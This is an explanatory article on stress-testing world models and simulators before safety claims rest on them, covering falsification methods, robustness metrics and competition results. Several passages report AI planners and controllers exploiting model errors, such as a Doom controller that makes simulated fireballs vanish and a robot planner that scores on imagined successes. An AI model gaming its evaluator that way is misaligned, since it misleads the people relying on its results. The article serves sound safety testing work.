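# Adversarial falsification of world models before relying on them for safety

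## Why a world model is attacked before a safety claim rests on it

A world model is any model that predicts what will happen, given a situation and a choice of actions. Some are hand-written physics simulators, and others are neural networks trained on recorded data. A bank's loss model, which estimates how its loans would fare in a recession, is also a world model. Robots and self-driving cars use world models to plan, and their developers use the models for testing. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company announcement, describes turning real robots and rooms into simulations where teams can train a robot's control software and evaluate it before and after deployment.

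Simulators are attractive because a crash in one hurts nobody, but their results carry over to the road only where the simulator and the road agree. Adversarial falsification is used to find where they disagree before anyone relies on the model. Testers use an optimizer, a program that looks for inputs that maximize or minimize a score, to search for the model's worst false predictions. Ordinary testing instead samples typical cases and measures how well the model does on them.

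### A proof about a car, and the number underneath it

Suppose the designers of a car want to show that it can always stop within 30 metres. A moving car has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Braking over a distance d removes energy μmgd, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for the grip between tyre and road. Setting the two equal cancels the mass and gives the braking distance:

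d = v² / (2μg)

The designers' model has μ = 0.8 everywhere, a reasonable figure for a dry road. For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) it predicts a stop in 25.5 m, so the car meets the 30-metre rule with 4.5 m to spare. (The formula starts the clock when the brakes bite and leaves out reaction time.)

If one short stretch of road has a friction coefficient of only 0.5, the same car needs 40.8 m to stop there. The algebra is correct, but the calculation used a coefficient of 0.8, which is false for that stretch.

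The clearest general statement of this dependence is the guaranteed safe AI proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the car, the world model is the braking formula with μ = 0.8, the specification is the 30-metre rule, and the proof is the short calculation above. The proof is still valid on the slippery stretch, but it assumes more friction than the road has there, so it doesn't establish that the car will satisfy the 30-metre rule.

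The proposal offers a scale of ambition for world models more than a procedure for checking them. The least ambitious option is a trained black-box simulator. Causal models that human experts audit in full are more ambitious, and models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law are more ambitious still. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical law "remain challenging to construct". For now, most world models will come without a proof that they are correct, so people will have to test them.

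Safeguarded AI, the British programme that developed around these ideas, has since changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so the programme stopped selecting a team to build specialised AI and put more into its mathematical tools. In the programme's restated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on letting powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely to come in time. The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity.

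The revised plan still depends on the model. Ammann describes planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model. As AI takes over writing proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme calls for tools that show auditors counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs.

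Such a monitor is useful, but it doesn't remove the need to search for the model's errors beforehand. Hard braking slows the car by about 7.8 m/s every second on a road with friction 0.8, and by about 4.9 m/s every second on the slippery patch. A monitor that learns about grip from braking will detect the difference promptly, but only once the car is already braking on the patch.

### Two kinds of falsification

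Engineers have used optimizers to find failures in simulation for years. This usually tests the system being simulated, though it can be mistaken for a test of the simulation itself. System falsification means searching inside a simulator for a case in which the system under test (the controller, vehicle or agent being tested) breaks a requirement, a precise statement of what it must always or never do. Model falsification means searching for a case in which the world model's prediction differs from reality, or from another trusted standard, by more than the safety claim allows.

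System falsification of the braking model, with speeds of up to 25 m/s, soon finds a failure. At 22 m/s the car needs 30.8 m to stop, which breaks the 30-metre rule. This is useful to the designers, who might respond by capping the speed at 20 m/s. A second search would then find no failures, however long it ran, because every road in the simulator has a friction of 0.8. For the same reason, neither search provides any evidence about the slippery patch.

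To find the patch, testers need a reference to check the model's predictions against. The reference can be the real world, a piece of hardware, or a more faithful simulator. Here, someone has to brake on various stretches of road and measure the braking distance. On the patch, the measured distance is 40.8 m, but the model predicted 25.5 m. This 15.3 m error exceeds the safety argument's 4.5 m margin, so it falsifies the model for this purpose. A one-metre error on another road would not, because it would be within the margin.

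Model falsification is the more demanding search because every probe needs a reference from outside the model. The search also can't find errors that the reference shares. A second simulator that modelled tyres and suspension in detail, but used a friction coefficient of 0.8 for every road, would make the same wrong prediction about the patch as the first.

Careful inspection of a world model can miss faults that comparison with a reference reveals. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models of games that language models had written as code. Of 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical audit of whether they were valid, but only 28 matched the reference versions exactly. The typical fault was added structure, such as a bidding level that the game does not have.

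Exact match is a strict standard, and some of the mismatches may be harmless. But safety quantities, such as whether an action can be reversed, are computed from the model, so an invented bidding level can change the safety result. According to the paper, a correct planner cannot compensate for that. These were also small symbolic games, for which a complete reference can exist, while nobody has one for a road network.

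### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose the testers do have a reference, and they measure 1,000 stops spread over ordinary driving, one of which happens to fall on the patch. If the model is exactly right about the other 999, its average error is about 1.5 cm, which is very low. But if a route planner uses the model and finds that the shortest route to the depot crosses the patch, it will choose that route every time. The patch accounted for a thousandth of the test data, but it is now part of every trip, and any emergency stop there overshoots the prediction by 15.3 m. The average error was correct for the mix of roads on which the testers braked, but it no longer applies because the planner's routes have a different mix.

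Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes a related point about vehicles that engineers have validated under particular conditions. Good prediction estimates what is likely, but safety assurance also has to cover what happens when those conditions no longer hold, for example when visibility fails. In the braking example, the weather stays the same, but the vehicle's own planner takes the vehicle out of the conditions that dominated the tests.

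That planner crosses the patch by accident, since the route would be the shortest whatever its grip. A worse case is a planner that chooses the patch because of the model's error. Suppose a better model has the right friction for every slippery road in the district except this one, which it still puts at 0.8, and the planner minimises travel time while keeping every stopping distance within 30 m. The planner slows the car on all the other slippery roads, so the patch looks like the only fast way through, and the planner picks it. This is the basic danger in optimizing against an imperfect model. Among many candidate plans, those with the best predicted scores include some that are good and some that the model overrates, and a harder search can turn up more of the overrated ones.

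In a classic demonstration, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on 10,000 episodes of random play to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation, scoring it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imitated monsters from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, though neither tactic works in the real game.

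With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, the controller averaged 2,086 steps inside the model and 193 in the real game, where moving at random averages 210. The gap is slightly weaker evidence that the controller exploited the model's errors, because at that setting the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model noisier, exploits became harder to find, and the best controller scored 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. With more noise still, the model became too hard to learn from, and the real score dropped to 753.

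Newer and much better models have the same problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot arm, trained inside a learned model that stayed fixed. In some of the planner's failures, the arm missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The paper notes that no improvement in the search could fix this. Instead, the researchers ran the planner in the actual task environment, collected the results, including the failures, and retrained the model and then the planner. This raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper leaves open when the exploitation will recur.

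Giving a planner more computing time can make its plans worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports that on one navigation task, more planning time kept lowering the predicted cost while the real success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.39. Six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested were little affected.

There is also a theorem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, by their expected reward J. A model is exploitable if there are two policies A and B such that

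J_model(A) > J_model(B) while J_real(B) > J_real(A).

In words, the model ranks A above B when B is actually better. For the car, A might be the route over the patch and B a longer, drier one. The paper proves that when policies may vary freely over time, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one reverses at least one pair outright. (This excludes the trivial case in which every policy scores the same.) A similar result holds for other large sets of policies. The paper concludes that predictive accuracy is necessary for efficient planning but does not guarantee safe planning.

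The theorem establishes that a reversal exists but doesn't give its size, so it doesn't prove that imperfect models are useless. The two policies might differ by a trivial amount, or be ones that no planner would ever consider. The paper goes on to give a looser definition that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe from larger ones. The practical problem for any particular model is therefore to find the reversals that are big enough to hurt someone and that a planner might reach.

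### The order of the work

Testers first write down the claim precisely, because no measurement can refute a statement as vague as "the model is accurate". They then search simulators for broken requirements and the most likely ways to fail, and learned models for false predictions. Physical experiments are slow and expensive, so testers pick the ones most likely to prove the model wrong, decide which questions need hardware or field trials, and replay simulated failures on a test track. People who did not build the model should attack it too, and banks have experience organising this.

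If the search finds no errors in the car's world model, how much that supports the safety claim depends on whether the testers would have found the slippery patch before the route planner did. This gets harder to establish as the planner gets stronger, and researchers disagree about whether testing can ever be enough for AI systems more capable than the people testing them.

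## State the claim to be refuted and how disagreement is measured

Testers have to replace "the model is good enough" with a claim that one experiment could overturn:

for every x in X: D(x) ≤ ε, where D(x) = d(M(x), R(x))

Here x is a single input, consisting of a starting state, the conditions around the system and the actions the system takes. X is the set of valid inputs, those that could occur in the real setting. M(x) is the model's prediction, and R(x) is the result from the reference. The function d turns these two into one number, the discrepancy D(x), and ε is the largest discrepancy at which the safety argument still holds.

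For the car, x is a stretch of road and a speed of up to 20 m/s, d is the difference between the predicted and measured braking distances, and ε is the 4.5 m margin. A single stop from 20 m/s on the slippery patch refutes the claim, even if the testers have recorded many good stops elsewhere.

The stretch of road has to be part of x even though the model doesn't use it. If x contained only the speed, testers could cover every input by braking only on one dry track. Variables that a model leaves out often reveal its errors, so X has to describe the world and not just the model's inputs.

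*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that studies also declare the hazard, the time horizon and the model version, among other things. This is sensible because errors have more time to grow over a longer horizon, and a retrained model is a new M that needs new tests.

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, treated testing this kind of claim as a search problem. They gave a model and its implementation the same starting conditions and input signals, then used an optimizer to search for a case in which the outputs differed by more than a stated tolerance. They use "conformance" to mean agreement within that tolerance.

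Some models predict a range instead of a single value. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, widen a model's ranges until they contain every measured run. The weakest claim about such a model is that each measurement lies inside the range predicted for that moment, so one measurement outside the range refutes it. This claim is enough for a safety limit because, if it holds, nothing outside the predicted range can happen. A stricter claim is that the model can reproduce the whole sequence of measurements.

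If the model predicts probabilities, a single run usually can't refute it. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compares how often two systems satisfy a requirement, which takes multiple runs.

### Which quantity to compare

Testers can compare raw predictions or the quantity that safety depends on. Comparing raw predictions can mislead when the model predicts camera images, because placing some noise one pixel too far to the left produces a large pixel error, but the vehicle may behave the same way. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore feeds the real and predicted images to the vehicle's position estimator or controller and compares the outputs. It also compares the number of unsafe events, although a model could get that number right and still predict crashes in the wrong places.

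The choice of which quantity to compare can reverse the conclusion. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a real vehicle with its simulator. The simulator's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, but its peak roll was about a tenth of the real value. Someone worried about rollovers would find the simulator much too pessimistic judging by acceleration and dangerously optimistic judging by roll. Both errors probably come from a simulated suspension that is too stiff.

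The comparison also has to use the same x on both sides. The real vehicle peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. A vehicle following a given curve has a higher turning rate at higher speed, so the researchers had to correct for speed before comparing turning rates.

*A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) compares a safety-specific measure of model error with the standard one, which is the largest gap between the model's path and the real one. The new measure covers only runs that the model predicts will be safe but that turn out unsafe, and it is based on how much clearance the model predicted in those runs. In a toy example, the system had to finish within 0.5 of a target. The standard measure gave an error of 0.43, so a controller would have had to bring the model within 0.07 of the target to guarantee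 that the real system succeeded. The new measure gave an error of zero, because the model's errors never turned a predicted success into a failure.

The same calculation works for the car. The model's largest error on the patch is 15.3 m. If designers subtract that from 30 m, they must require a predicted stopping distance of at most 14.7 m, which limits the speed to about 15.2 m/s. But the car can actually stop within 30 m on the patch from speeds up to about 17.2 m/s, where the model predicts 18.75 m, so a limit of 18.75 m on the predicted distance is enough and allows the higher speed.

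Ghosh and colleagues estimate their measure from random scenarios. With 2,964 scenarios, they can be almost certain that the estimate holds for at least 99% of scenarios drawn the same way. That would not protect the car, because the patch accounted for only a thousandth of ordinary stops and could fall entirely within the remaining 1%.

### Small errors in timing

Suppose the brakes engage at 1.0 s in the model and at 1.1 s in the real car. At 1.05 s, the model predicts a deceleration of 7.8 m/s² and the car has none. A moment-by-moment comparison gives an error as large as if the car's brakes had failed, although the two deceleration curves differ only by a delay of 0.1 s.

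Abbas and colleagues deal with this by allowing a tolerance τ in time as well as a tolerance ε in value. Two curves are (τ, ε)-close if every point on each has a counterpart on the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. Where testers can observe switches between modes, such as gear changes, both points must also come after the same number of switches. With τ = 0.15 s, every point on the car's braking curve has an exact counterpart on the model's, and the apparent failure disappears.

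The tolerance in time must also be subtracted from the safety margin. At 20 m/s the car covers 3 m in 0.15 s. If the 30 m distance is measured from where the brakes take effect in the model, a τ of 0.15 s uses up 3 m of the 4.5 m margin and leaves 1.5 m for all other errors.

A larger τ usually permits a smaller ε, so testers can fix one and search for the smallest value of the other. Abbas and colleagues did this for a simple transmission model and a much more detailed commercial engine model. With τ at 0.0005 s, the smallest ε for which the search found no counterexample was about 4.88. That number is hard to interpret because the output combined engine speed in revolutions per minute with vehicle speed in miles per hour, and an error of 4.88 would be trivial for engine speed but noticeable for vehicle speed.

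Closeness in this sense can also miss repeated events. If testers compare only the curves, a brake that releases three times in a tenth of a second can be close to one that releases once, because several points on one curve may match the same point on the other. The Skorokhod metric avoids this by stretching and squeezing the time axis of one curve to fit the other, without changing the order of events. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) proves that a rich class of timed requirements carries over between systems that are close in this stricter sense.

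A requirement that one system meets does not carry over unchanged to a nearby system. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) derives rules for rewriting the requirement so that the nearby system meets the new version. Roughly, the rules loosen limits by ε and deadlines by τ.

### From the safety margin to the threshold

If the model's error never exceeds ε, designers can keep the real path out of every forbidden region by enlarging each region by ε and keeping the model's path out of the enlarged regions. The threshold is therefore the largest error they can tolerate, which equals the clearance that the model predicts. For the car, this is 4.5 m.

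That figure is for 20 m/s, and it is too strict at lower speeds. From 15 m/s the model predicts a stopping distance of 14.3 m, but the car needs 22.9 m on the patch. The error of 8.6 m refutes the claim even though the car stops with 7 m to spare. Testers could let the threshold vary with the input, ε(x) = 30 − M(x), and count only errors in the dangerous direction, D(x) = R(x) − M(x). But then D(x) ≤ ε(x) simplifies to R(x) ≤ 30, so the claim no longer involves the model's prediction, only whether the real car stops within 30 m.

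Abbas and colleagues give several reasons for comparing behaviour as well as testing the requirement directly. Testers may not be able to observe everything in a bought-in component, some requirements exist only in plain language, and much of what a complex system does has no written requirement at all. A general claim about the model's accuracy can also be reused when the requirement changes. However, comparing behaviour requires a stricter threshold and produces some refutations that turn out to be harmless.

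A middle option is to let the bound on the model's error vary with the state and the action without tying it to a particular requirement. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network for this, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with randomness. Both use a more detailed simulator as the reference.

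### The smallest deviation that breaks a requirement

A subtraction gives the margin for a car that simply brakes. It is much harder to find when a controller keeps reacting, because an early error changes all its later actions. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, search for the answer. They represent possible errors as changes to the simulator's parameters, such as a vehicle's mass, and write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for how quantities must behave over time. With δ for the changed parameters and δ₀ for the normal ones, the problem is:

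minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖, subject to some run with parameters δ breaking the requirement

The search has an outer layer that proposes a deviation and an inner layer that runs an ordinary system falsification in the altered simulator. The inner layer continues after the first failure it finds because the outer layer uses the severity of the worst run to choose the next deviation.

For the car at 20 m/s, the answer is a fall in friction from 0.80 to 0.68, a deviation of 0.12. A formula can give a cautious estimate of this deviation without a search. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) bounds the extra safety cost by a constant times the average mismatch in the parameters. The constant is a limit on how fast the cost can change. Between friction 0.68 and 0.80, the braking distance changes by at most about 44 m per unit of friction,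 so this kind of bound would allow a deviation of only 0.10.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used adaptive cruise control, which must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The deviations from the normal settings included changes in how sharply that vehicle could speed up or slow down. With a conventional controller, random sampling found one violation in 300 attempts, while CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer that moves its sampling towards promising regions, found five. The nearest violation was 0.64 from the normal settings on a normalised scale. With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the nearest was only 0.11 away. A simulator accurate enough to test the conventional controller could therefore be too inaccurate to test the learned one.

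Using such a number directly as the threshold would be risky, since a better search might find a smaller deviation. In a follow-up, *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared search methods on a simulated car that drives in a circle between two walls. The smallest violating deviation was 0.143 with a one-layer search, 0.102 with a two-layer search, and 0.068 with a two-layer search and an extra heuristic. Each method had a budget of about 10,000 simulations per run. Relying on the first figure would have overestimated the tolerance by at least a factor of two.

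Distance between parameters is also a crude measure. In the 2023 paper's example, a cart's mass and driving force both increase, so the deviation is large, but the cart may move much as before. And the search covers only errors that the parameters can express. If a simulator has one friction setting for every road, changing it can't produce a slippery patch on an otherwise dry route.

### Drawing the set of valid inputs

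The claim can be true but useless if X is too narrow, for example if it covers only dry roads. In their 2023 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no violation in 1,200 attempts on a fuel-control system. They attribute this to the system being robust throughout the range of sensor errors that Toyota had supplied. This result doesn't show whether real sensors stay within that range.

If X is too wide, the search returns failures that could never happen. A common benchmark, a simulated automatic transmission, lets the throttle vary from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325 independently, so an optimizer can press both pedals at once. In Zhenya Zhang's *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020), a standard search tool found 264 inputs that broke a requirement, but only three of them never pressed both pedals at once.

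The remedy is to build the constraint into the search. One method changes the goal to "obey the constraint and break the requirement". A second scores an input on the constraint first, and considers the requirement only once the input is valid. A third does the same but saves time by not simulating invalid inputs. No method was best in every case. For a rule that speed must stay below 120, the first method found valid failures in 18 of 30 runs, the second in two and the third in none. For another speed rule, the unconstrained tool had reported failures in 18 of 30 runs, but none of the three methods found a valid one.

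Ranges and constraints are harder to write for images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that automated validators accepted 84% of generated test inputs, but the inputs did not always keep their expected label.

Testers should be cautious about calling an input impossible. Some drivers, for example, press the accelerator and brake together. If X leaves that case out, the safety argument needs something that prevents it, such as a device that cuts the throttle whenever the driver brakes.

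## Search a simulator for violations of a requirement

Once testers have written down a requirement and a set of valid inputs, they can start by searching for violations using only the simulator. This search is called system falsification, and most of its methods come from engineers who test cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems run by software, such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers. The methods also matter for world models, because the same search can find errors in the simulator if testers change the score that guides it.

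### The falsification loop

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, and testers want to know whether the lead car can drive in a way that makes the gap dangerously small. The lead car's speed can change at every instant, which gives an optimizer far too many values to choose. Testers therefore describe the speed with a few numbers called control points, such as the speed at seven evenly spaced times. They also choose whether the speed between control points stays constant, changes linearly, or follows a smooth curve.

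The search then repeats four steps:

1. The optimizer picks values for the control points and, if it can vary, the starting state.
2. The simulator runs with those inputs.
3. A program called a monitor gives the run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it.
4. If the value is negative, the search stops and returns the failing input. Otherwise the optimizer uses the value to choose the next input, until the search budget runs out.

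In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) searched a simulated automatic transmission for a violation, which was a run in which the car reached 120 km/h and the engine reached 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). The search used seven control points to set the throttle over 30 seconds, and it found a violation after 41 simulations.

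The loop only has to run the simulator, so it works on industrial models that are too complicated for a proof. But testing can prove that counterexamples exist, not that there are none, as Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022) note in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness values

Testers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, which combines simple comparisons such as "gap > 2" with words about time. At any one moment, "gap > 2" scores the gap minus 2. The other rules build on such scores:

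| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| always A (over a stretch of time) | the lowest score of A in that stretch |
| eventually A (over a stretch of time) | the highest score of A in that stretch |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |

For the requirement "the gap always exceeds 2 m", a run's score is its smallest gap minus 2. Runs with smallest gaps of 7, 3 and 1 m score 5, 1 and −1. A pass-or-fail test would treat the first two runs alike, but the score shows that the second came much closer to failing, so the optimizer has reason to try similar inputs next.

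The rules can be nested. "The gap always returns above 20 m within ten seconds" becomes "always (eventually, within 10 s, gap > 20)". For each moment, the monitor finds the largest gap in the next ten seconds and subtracts 20. It then takes the lowest result across all moments. "If A, then B" has no separate rule because it means "not A, or B".

Abbas and colleagues also use the robustness value as a measure of how much error a run can tolerate. If a run scores 5, any other run that stays less than 5 m from it at every moment gets the same verdict. But the score doesn't measure how wrong the simulator is or how likely the run is. Adaptive stress testing takes the run's likelihood into account.

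### Which optimizer to use

The score can jump when the system switches modes, and testers usually can't calculate its gradient, so they use optimizers that need only the scores.

Random search draws new inputs without using the scores. It is easy to run on many computers at once and works well when failures are common.

Simulated annealing takes steps from its current input x to a nearby input x′. If x′ has a lower score f, it always moves there. Otherwise it moves with probability

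exp(−β (f(x′) − f(x)))

With β = 1, the search accepts a step from a score of 1 up to a score of 3 with a probability of about 14%. Occasional steps that raise the score help the search escape from a dip that doesn't lead to a failure. Simulated annealing raises β over time, so the search wanders at first and settles later. Abbas and colleagues used a similar method that adjusts β to keep the numbers of accepted and rejected steps about equal.

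They compared it with random search over 100 runs of up to 1,000 simulations each. On two easy transmission requirements, random search succeeded every time, while the guided search failed in three or four runs. On a harder one, the guided search succeeded in 51 runs and random search in none. The pattern was the same for a signal converter, where they could make failures rarer by narrowing the range of inputs. With the widest range, the guided search succeeded 84 times and random search 81 times. With the narrowest, the guided search succeeded 21 times and random search once.

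The cross-entropy method works in batches. It might draw 100 inputs from a probability distribution, keep the ten with the lowest scores, fit the distribution to those ten and draw again. This suits testers who can run a whole batch in parallel, but the distribution may narrow to one group of failures and miss others.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the most promising next input. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. According to Ramezani and colleagues, the method works best with continuous inputs and a moderate number of parameters, but has trouble with systems that switch between modes, such as gearboxes.

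Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, compared four optimizers and three ways of scoring, and found that the best choice depended on both the model and the requirement. Graded scores usually helped, but an optimizer called SNOBFIT did surprisingly well with only pass-or-fail results. Ramezani and colleagues report that SNOBFIT tended to try extreme values when it had no information about where to search.

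That observation led them to a simple method that alternates between random inputs and "corners", where every parameter is at its minimum or maximum. Given 1,000 simulations per run, it found violations of more requirements than random inputs or corners alone, and outperformed Nelder–Mead, a classic local optimizer. Their best method overall also searched along random lines through the input space. Trying some corners first takes little compute, but trying them all is infeasible for long inputs, since ten parameters have 1,024 corners and 20 have more than a million.

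### The tools

S-TaLiRo and Breach are MATLAB toolboxes that supply the whole search loop, and several newer tools build on them. Breach takes requirements in signal temporal logic, while S-TaLiRo was built around the closely related metric temporal logic. Ψ-TaLiRo, also written PSY-TaLiRo, is the Python version of S-TaLiRo.

Many current tools enter ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for software that tests or verifies such systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight tools in the 2026 falsification category. FReaK took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

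| Tool | How it chooses the next input |
|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | Fits a fast approximation to a slow simulator, searches the approximation, and checks any failure on the original |
| ATheNA | Runs simulated annealing on a mix of the robustness value and a score that an engineer writes by hand |
| CRLFal | Trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the input step by step, rewarding behaviour that contributes to a violation |
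| FalCAuN | Learns a simplified machine with discrete states and uses a model checker to find a violation in it |
| FlexiFal | Fits a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the input |
| ForeSee | Chooses which parts of the requirement to score, then runs CMA-ES |
| GLLMPro | Asks a language model for batches of inputs |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Lets testers swap optimizers; its main entry applies Bayesian optimization to all of a model's requirements together |
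| FReaK (2025) | Fits a linear approximation and computes the reachable path that comes closest to a violation |

ATheNA's results depend partly on how well its users know the system. For one gear requirement, the team's hand-written score steered the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%, and gave the robustness value no weight. An engineer who knows a system well can reasonably do this, but testers of an unfamiliar system would not know which settings to aim for.

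### What the competition found

The 2026 benchmarks include the automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a chain of five cars, a magnet positioned by a neural network, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and five synthetic models. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Teams choose the shape of the input signals in one version of the contest and must use steps of fixed length in the other. An organiser replays the submitted failures to check them, but the checking software doesn't yet cover every model.

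Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. The results were uneven, as on the transmission requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) show in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* that full throttle with no braking takes the car only to 120.2. With free input shapes, random search, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry found no violation in any run. CRLFal found one in all ten runs, after 31 simulations on average, and so did Part-X, another optimizer in Ψ-TaLiRo, after 35. However, Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry was at a disadvantage because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements.

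For two requirements, no 2026 tool that tried free input shapes found a violation. One requires the condenser's pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds of the run, and the other sets three conditions on the magnet's movement. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FReaK violated both in all ten runs in 2025, averaging 45 simulations for the condenser and 192 for the magnet. FReaK succeeded in every run on all 21 free-shape requirements that it entered. The requirements hadn't become harder by 2026, and the field did worse on these two because FReaK, its strongest competitor, was missing.

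The condenser shows that searches can miss a real failure. Several tools using different methods found nothing in ten runs each, although testers already knew how to find the failure. If FReaK had not entered, those results would have looked like good evidence of safety.

No tool in either year found a violation of the synthetic requirement SB2. Unlike the condenser, SB2 has no known violation, so the results don't show whether violations are hard to find or don't exist.

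### Language models as falsifiers

To make a car go too fast, an engineer would press the throttle and leave the brake alone. A numerical optimizer has to find this combination by trial and error, because the throttle and brake are only numbers to it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore replaced the optimizer with a language model in a tool called LLM-Falsifier.

At each step, the prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the last ten simulations with their scores. It also includes the moment that determined each score, which for a speed limit is when the car was fastest. The language model then outputs one new set of control points. The main tests used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with high reasoning effort. To save money, the researchers limited the method to 100 simulations per run. They compared it with random search and the 2025 competition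 tools, which had up to 1,500 simulations.

LLM-Falsifier came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, it found a failure on the first simulation in all ten runs. The table shows some of its best and worst results with free input shapes. Each result is the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs. A dash means there is no random-search result.

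| Requirement | Random search | Best confirmed 2026 result | FReaK (2025) | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 | 0 | CRLFal: 10 (31) | 10 (5) | 10 (1) |
| First gear, once engaged, holds for 2.5 s | 1 (923) | ForeSee: 10 (34) | 10 (9) | 0 |
| Last two cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8 | 0 | CRLFal: 8 (44) | 10 (177) | 5 (59) |
| Magnet settles near its target | 10 (39) | Part-X: 10 (15) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
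| Magnet meets three movement conditions | – | none | 10 (192) | 10 (1) |
| Condenser pressure stays in range | – | none | 10 (45) | 0 |

Input names clearly helped with the car. In a separate test, the smaller gpt-5-nano needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit when its prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, and it failed in one run. Adding the requirement and the input names to the prompt cut the average to 1.4, with no failures. The researchers also tested an open-source model, which wrote in its reasoning, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

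But input names can't explain the success on the magnet's three-condition requirement, because gpt-5-nano found a violation on its first attempt even when the inputs were numbered instead of named. Perhaps language models favour simple inputs, such as constant values, that random search almost never produces. Adding information to the prompt sometimes lowered the success rate. On one requirement for the chain of cars, gpt-5-nano succeeded in all ten runs with the barest prompt and in seven with the fullest.

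LLM-Falsifier's worst result was on the settling requirement, where it succeeded in only one run while random search succeeded in all of them. It never succeeded on a looser version of that requirement, two gear requirements or the condenser. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues blame the gear failures on scores that stay flat because a gear is a whole number.

GLLMPro's 2026 results suggest that the small budget and the smooth input shapes also mattered. GLLMPro used GPT-5, step-shaped inputs and up to 1,500 simulations. It found violations of both gear requirements in every run, after an average of 36 and 161 simulations. It also found violations of the looser settling requirement in every run, after an average of 170 simulations, well over LLM-Falsifier's limit. But random search with the same step-shaped inputs needed only 21 and 48 simulations for the gear requirements, so the language model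 did not help there.

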